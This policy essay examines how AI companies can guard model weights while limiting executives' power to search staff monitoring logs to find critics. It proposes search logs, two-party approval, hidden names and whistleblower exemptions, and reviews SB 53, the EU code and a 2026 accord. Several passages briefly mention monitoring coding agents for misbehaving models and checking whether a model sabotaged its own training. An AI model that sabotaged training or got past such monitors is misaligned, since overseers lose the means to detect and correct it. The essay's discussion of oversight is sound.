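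By October 2026 Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It is meant to reveal an attacker who has secretly altered or replaced a model after training, and it would also catch an executive who tried this, provided someone else ran the check. The company now digitally signs all the text that its models produce internally, and the signatures have caught one harmless fault. The system needs no information about what employees think, but like a digital fingerprint of the weights, it does not detect a loyalty that somebody inserted during training.

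### The case for concentrating on weights

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for protecting weights first. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, replies to people who think AI companies can't keep anything from a determined state, or can do so only by crippling their research.

Brundage accepts much of their case. He thinks no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved the speed of its research for security would lose its lead. Researchers might also leave if security became too annoying. He concludes that companies should choose something they can protect without too much disruption, and weights suit this well because they are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them. He compares them to the secret keys that secure internet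 traffic. Billions of people depend on these keys every day, but very few can access them, and their owners routinely keep them safe.

Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic insights would be too difficult and disruptive, because people can pass them on easily and AI research depends on conversation. Strict secrecy could destroy the advantage it was meant to protect. Insights are also of little use without computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. He would still protect some insights for a while, and he would not restrict access to every model.

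He argues about cost and barely discusses dissent, but dissenters would still benefit, because a company that followed his argument would have much less reason to read messages or restrict conversations.

The case for guarding the weights instead of watching the staff depends largely on what a foreign state could do with stolen ideas. Thiergart agrees that insights are much harder to secure than weights and that government-style compartments would reduce productivity too much. But she counts the theft of insights among the main dangers, because stolen insights can speed up a rival's research and help it plan sabotage. An egress limit won't protect a training method, because a written description of the method is small enough to get through.

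A rival can also train its own model to imitate another developer's model's answers, which is called distillation, and no cap on weights prevents this. Brundage replies that the copies have so far been worse than the originals, so the weights are still worth stealing.

### How much monitoring remains

A company with good controls on its weights still needs to watch the people who can defeat those controls, including anyone who can raise the cap, approve access, sign code for the enclave or handle the machines. A spy agency that could no longer get the weights through an ordinary researcher would try to recruit one of these people, so the company has good reason to vet them and record what they do on protected systems.

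This group could be small. In the invented example of a company with 5,000 staff, a detector that covered everyone flagged an average of six of the 20 worried employees. Suppose the company used it on only 150 people with power over the weights. If worried employees were spread evenly among the staff, this group would include an average of 0.6 of them, and the detector would flag 0.18. The group may include more, because researchers who examine the inside of models work close to the weights. If it included half of the worried employees, the detector would flag an average of three. Watching only what people do on the protected machines, not their email, should reduce the number further.

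The people designing SL5 don't expect technical controls to replace monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues combine their hardware cap with vetting and monitoring at every sensitivity level. But they want to prevent sabotage and protect research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs, as well as the weights. A company concerned only with stolen weights and keys may need fewer of their building rules. They don't offer the same choice for staff monitoring, although the same reasoning would apply.

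Anthropic is increasing its monitoring while it improves its controls on weights. By January 2027 it aims to have "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all its critical AI development work. It will use AI to search these records for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Besides guarding against theft, it wants to know whether a person or one of its own models has sabotaged or manipulated its training.

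Controls on the weights alone serve that second purpose least well, because people who tamper with training do it through work they are allowed to do. But the monitoring need not cover everything employees write. In February 2026 Anthropic described an AI system that looked for misbehaving models by checking samples of what the company's coding agents did for more than 90 per cent of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which software filtered and summarised. A researcher who studies how to control AI read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A small minority of staff had opted out, some to protect customers' data.

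## Who holds the logs and who may search them

The third step of the argument, that executives control the monitoring records, is true at most companies because the security team that keeps the records works for them. Even a company that concentrates on protecting its weights has to monitor the people who can bypass those protections, so some records will always exist. The important issue is therefore log custody, meaning who stores the records, who may search them and who checks the searches.

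### An ordinary request

A hypothetical company has 5,000 staff and no special rules about its logs. An outside evaluator hired to test an unreleased model asks a pointed question in a meeting. An executive suspects that an employee prompted the question and asks the head of security who has been talking to the evaluator.

An analyst searches the central log system for the evaluator's email domain and gets 60 names. Most had only exchanged contracts or calendar invitations with the evaluator. The analyst sorts the list by number of messages and reads what the top five wrote. One of them, a researcher, had told the evaluator that the company ran a safety test twice and reported the better result. By evening the executive has the researcher's name, the message and the other 59 names.

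Nobody in this case broke a rule. The head of security answered a superior's question about confidential information, which is part of the job. The only record of the search is a line in a query history that the security team keeps.

### What NIST's audit rules would change

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that the SL5 draft supplements, includes a family of controls for audit records. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the basic one, AU-9, which requires an organisation to protect its logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to send an alert when it detects any of these. The executive's request would not trigger an alert, because the analyst had permission to search the logs.

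AU-9 has stricter optional additions, one of which lets only certain administrators manage the logging system. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that people whom the system audits might otherwise switch off the recording or alter the records. NIST was worried about insiders who cover their tracks, whereas an executive looking for a critic wants the records complete and accurate.

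Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists two more additions. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve the movement or deletion of audit records. AU-9(6), which comes closest to a rule about searches, restricts read-only access to users or roles that the organisation names. A company that adopted both would need two people to approve a deletion, but a single analyst on its approved list could read the whole log.

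Another NIST control, AC-5 (separation of duties), divides work so that nobody can abuse their privileges without an accomplice. The staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit functions. At the invented company, different teams would manage permissions and logs, but both would still answer to the same executives.

The rules for insider-threat programmes, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, have a similar weakness. The head of a government agency appoints a senior official to run and oversee the programme, and the agency assesses its own performance. Inspectors general and congressional committees also oversee federal agencies. If a company copied only the internal arrangement, its chief executive would appoint an official who checks their own work.

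Some of NIST's advice could help employees. grokify's *AU*, another copy of the audit family, covers the logging policy that an organisation must write. NIST wants the security and privacy programmes to develop that policy together, so a privacy officer might ask for limits on searches before anyone has a particular critic in mind. But NIST doesn't prescribe those limits, so a company could follow all of this guidance and still handle the executive's request much as before.

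### What the SL5 draft leaves open

The SL5 draft contains no rule about who holds monitoring records or who may search them. It mentions logging only in passing. For example, the company logs what escorted visitors do in a Red Zone and keeps tamper-evident records of its checks that chips are running approved software. Thiergart and colleagues leave the techniques for monitoring staff and the thresholds that trigger action to the separate document on sensitivity levels.

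The complete SL5 standard will build on existing government baselines. NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems restrict who may manage the logs, so the standard will probably include some protection against tampering. The baselines are less likely to supply protection against improper searches, and the task force would probably have to write that itself.

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its secure facilities. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies to a company that reviews its own searches of staff records.

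### Recording and approving each search

The easiest rule to adopt is to log the searches themselves. The system records who ran each search, what they looked for, what reason they gave and how many results they got. It stores these records where neither the searcher nor the executives can edit them, which stops people from running searches and later denying them. The records take up almost no storage. But a spy in the security team could read them to find out whom the company suspects, so few people should have access.

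A search log is useless if nobody reads it. An independent reviewer who checks 2 per cent of searches at random has a 2 per cent chance of seeing a single improper search, and a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 30. The reviewer would do better to check every search that names an employee who isn't the subject of an open case.

Leaders could evade the rule by having an analyst export a large part of the logs on a plausible pretext, then searching the copy themselves, where nothing records their queries. NIST's two-person rule for moving audit records would help if the company treats copying records as moving them.

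Two-party approval of searches is stricter. It stops an analyst from looking up a colleague out of curiosity, and an executive from getting a search done through a friend on the security team. It also causes delay, which could matter during a theft. The earlier example had 2 terabytes of weights and an egress limit of 1 gigabyte a day. Under that limit, a thief could take at most 0.025 per cent of the weights during a 12-hour wait for approval. Without the limit, the whole model could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. A company with good controls on its weights can therefore accept much stricter rules on searching its staff's records.

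NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of two-person rules when public safety requires an immediate response. A company can avoid most of that risk by letting the security team block an employee's transfer or account at once, and requiring approval only to read the employee's messages. Because someone could also use a block to punish a critic, blocks should lapse after a few days unless the approvers confirm them.

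A chief executive can defeat two-party approval by appointing both approvers. If both owe their jobs to the chief executive, the second adds little more than a witness. The company could let employees elect one of the approvers, or let non-executive board members choose them. Drawing the approvers by lot for each request would stop an executive from looking for a compliant one. The search log should also include refused requests, so that an executive can't reword one and try again unnoticed.

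### Hiding names until a second body agrees

A detector can show analysts a code instead of a name. An analyst might see that person 4821 opened 30 documents from other teams and wrote to a new outside address, but only a second body can find out who person 4821 is. This prevents idle browsing and keeps executives from automatically learning the names of everyone the software flags by mistake.

The company can enforce the rule mathematically by encrypting the list of names and splitting the key. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The security team holds one point on the line and the second body holds another. The two points determine the line, and so the key. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, which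 ensures that a single point reveals nothing about the key. If a third body holds another point on the same line, any two of the three can reveal a name, so one body's absence won't delay an urgent case.

The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged about 57 of 5,000 staff, including six worried employees in touch with outsiders. Suppose analysts can clear 80 per cent of the ordinary employees without knowing their names, but only half of the worried ones, because their contacts with outsiders are real. The analysts would then ask for about 14 names, including those of three worried employees. Hiding names halves the number of worried employees the company identifies, but raises their share of those identified from roughly a tenth to a fifth. The second body should expect most of the people it is asked to name to be innocent.

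Replacing names with codes makes security alerts harder to assess, because analysts lose context. An analyst who knew that person 4821 had just changed teams might dismiss the alert in a minute. The company can add such details, but each one makes the person easier to recognise. If only two safety researchers work in the London office, the office and job title identify a person almost as well as a name. An executive could use these details to work out who someone is, or could bypass the codes by searching the mail server, where the original records still carry names. The restrictions therefore also have to cover the systems that feed the central log.

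### Limits on purpose, time and contacts

A written rule could limit searches of the logs to investigations of theft, sabotage and intrusions. This would not weaken security, but it would give staff little protection on its own, because an executive can describe almost any critic as a suspected leaker. The rule is useful mainly because it gives the people who approve searches grounds to refuse, and gives a court a standard for judging what the company did.

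Deletion is more reliable, since nobody can search a record that no longer exists, but it conflicts with governments' advice to keep logs for a long time. One solution is to keep different records for different periods. For example, a company might keep records of data volumes and reads of the weight files for three years, the recipients of messages for 90 days and the text of messages for 30 days. This would weaken the protection of ideas more than the protection of weights, because an investigator who discovered after a year that a training technique had leaked would find much of the evidence deleted.

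Leaders can block deletion with a legal hold, an order to preserve records because the company expects a lawsuit. A hold that names a critic could keep that person's messages available indefinitely, so someone independent should see the list of holds.

The company can also have software delete the record of any message to a regulator, a lawyer or a board member before it reaches the central log system. This prevents the most harmful use of the logs, which is searching for people who have made protected disclosures. A spy would gain little from the exemption for regulators, since sending a stolen file to a regulator doesn't get it to the spy's employer. The exemption for lawyers is more difficult because the company can't list every lawyer in advance, and a spy might hire one or pose as one. The company could exempt only short messages to lawyers, which would cover a request for advice but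 not an archive of code.

If the logs omit messages to exempt addresses and only 20 of the 5,000 employees ever send one, a gap in someone's log makes them a likely whistleblower. Suppose the company adds health insurers, pension providers and other common personal contacts to the list, so that 2,000 employees have gaps. Someone with a gap would then have only a 1 per cent chance of being one of the 20. Leaders could still weaken the rule by leaving a regulator off the list, and the exemption doesn't hide which documents an employee opened before writing.

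Outside evaluators are a difficult case for such a list because employees send them confidential material as part of their work. An evaluator could therefore be the route for a genuine leak as well as the recipient of a warning. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of these contacts but let nobody search them without an outside reviewer's consent.

### Covering executives and reviewing cases

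Under equal coverage, the company logs executives' activity with the same software it uses for everyone else and keeps the logs for the same length of time. This makes it harder for an executive to steal or alter a model unnoticed. It may also give executives a personal reason to want strict rules on searches. But the central log system then contains records of mergers and board business, which makes it more attractive to spies. Executives can get around the rule by obtaining exemptions, using private phones or working through an assistant's account. The board should at least receive a list of the exemptions. The results of any search concerning the chief executive need to go to someone else.

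After a search, an outside reviewer who can see every case can check whether the company treats critics and other employees alike, which the accused employee can rarely do. Suppose 20 employees broke the same rule on confidential information, four of them were known critics, and the company dismissed three people, all critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance that all would be critics was 1 in 285. The critics might have done something worse than the others, but the company would need to explain why it dismissed only them.

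The reviewers would know both company secrets and the names of suspects, so they would need vetting and protection. Review also takes time, and an innocent employee may be suspended until it ends. Leaders could choose a friendly reviewer, narrow the reviewer's remit, or record a dismissal as poor performance so that the case never reaches the reviewer.

There are already doubts about the independence of outside checks on AI models. Desai (2026), whose own company sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Reviewers of staff cases would also lack an agreed method. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security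 priorities, which suggests that good protocols don't exist yet. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits and could profit from the recommendation.

### The same request under all the rules

At a company with all of these rules, an executive who wants to know which employees have been talking to the evaluator has to file a written request. Talking to an evaluator isn't theft, sabotage or intrusion, so the executive gives a possible leak of confidential test results as the reason. The request stays in the search log regardless of the outcome.

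The system draws two approvers by lot, one from the security team and one from a panel that the staff elected. They ask which result leaked. The executive can point only to the evaluator's question in the meeting, and the evaluator's contract entitles it to ask about tests. The approvers refuse the request, so the executive learns nothing about the 60 employees. The outside reviewer will see the refused request.

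If the evaluator had instead quoted a secret training method that its contract didn't cover, the approvers and the outside reviewer would allow a narrow search for people who opened the document describing the method and wrote to the evaluator in the following weeks. In this example, the search returns four codes, each standing for one employee. Two of these people sent only calendar invitations, so the analyst asks the second body for the names of the other two. One is a vice-president, who appears because the company logs its executives too. The researcher who complained about the safety test never opened the document, so she or he doesn't appear in the results. The outside reviewer hears from both suspects before the company disciplines anybody.

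This might take four days instead of an afternoon. If the security team had seen weights leaving the building on Monday, it could still have cut off the transfer immediately. The delay would do more harm if someone were passing on a series of technical secrets, since each could be sent in a short message.

The executive has other ways to identify the researcher. Managers may know who deals with the evaluator, and the company can call employees in and ask to see their phones, as OpenAI reportedly did in September 2026. Rules on log custody don't prevent this, but they make it harder for the executive to know whom to call in.

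The third step of the argument therefore holds under ordinary arrangements, even if the company complies with NIST's audit controls. It fails if someone the executives can't appoint or dismiss can refuse a search. A company can create such a position voluntarily, but its leaders can usually abolish it, which is a reason to look for the same protection in law.

### California's SB 53 and the European code

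SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, addresses both weight security and protection for staff. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because this includes modification by insiders, it covers an executive who tampers with a model as well as a spy who copies it.

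The law also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, so this law extends protection to reports of dangers that break no law. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a security engineer who happens to find a hidden test result may not qualify.

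SB 53 also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least every quarter, except for any report that accuses them. The law has no rule on searching logs, which could undermine the channel. If an employee fills in the anonymous form on a work laptop, the company's logs may show who opened the page and when. An accused executive who can't read the report might still find its author with one search. Excluding the channel from the central log system would prevent this with very little loss of security.

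A search log could also make SB 53's whistleblower protections easier to enforce. An employee who sues must first show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A log showing that somebody searched the employee's messages two days after the report would help the employee make the first showing, and without a log there may be no evidence of the search.

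The final version of the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security offers providers of the most advanced models one way to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is voluntary. The security measures include background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, and training to recognise insider threats.

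The same chapter commits companies to a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This protection extends beyond safety staff, unlike SB 53's. Its definition of retaliation covers poor evaluations and a hostile working environment as well as dismissal, so it might help a critic who keeps the job but is punished in other ways.

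Neither the law nor the code specifies who may search the records that background checks and insider-threat measures produce. A company could specify this in the framework it already has to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has headings for security mitigations, independent external assessors and a healthy risk culture. Rules on who holds the logs and who may search them would fit under any of these headings, and executives would find published rules harder to ignore quietly.

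### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its contents. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
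- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

As webindia123 reports the text, the outside auditor and the board committee oversee the monitoring of models. Very similar bodies could supervise searches of staff records, but the text as reported doesn't mention employee surveillance, weight theft or whistleblowers.

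Monitoring AI agents and monitoring staff overlap when employees work through agents, because the agents' records also contain the employees' prompts. An auditor testing whether the company could detect a misbehaving agent would probably examine those records. But under the accord, the auditor checks only whether the monitoring works as intended. A company that caught every rogue agent would pass, and the auditor might well recommend more logging, even if executives also read the prompts to find out which employees doubted them.

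The accord may also make the executive's question in the example more common. Each signatory has promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so more employees will have to talk to one, and the accord as reported does not protect them when they do.

A company could extend the arrangement itself by sending the search log to the board committee, letting the committee choose the approvers and asking the outside auditor to examine a sample of staff cases. The auditor would need different skills for this, since judging whether a dismissal was fair has little in common with testing a model for dangerous abilities. The committee would also need to be independent of the chief executive.

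Nothing obliges a company to do this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law. A law that only copied the accord's four layers would still leave executives free to search their employees' records.
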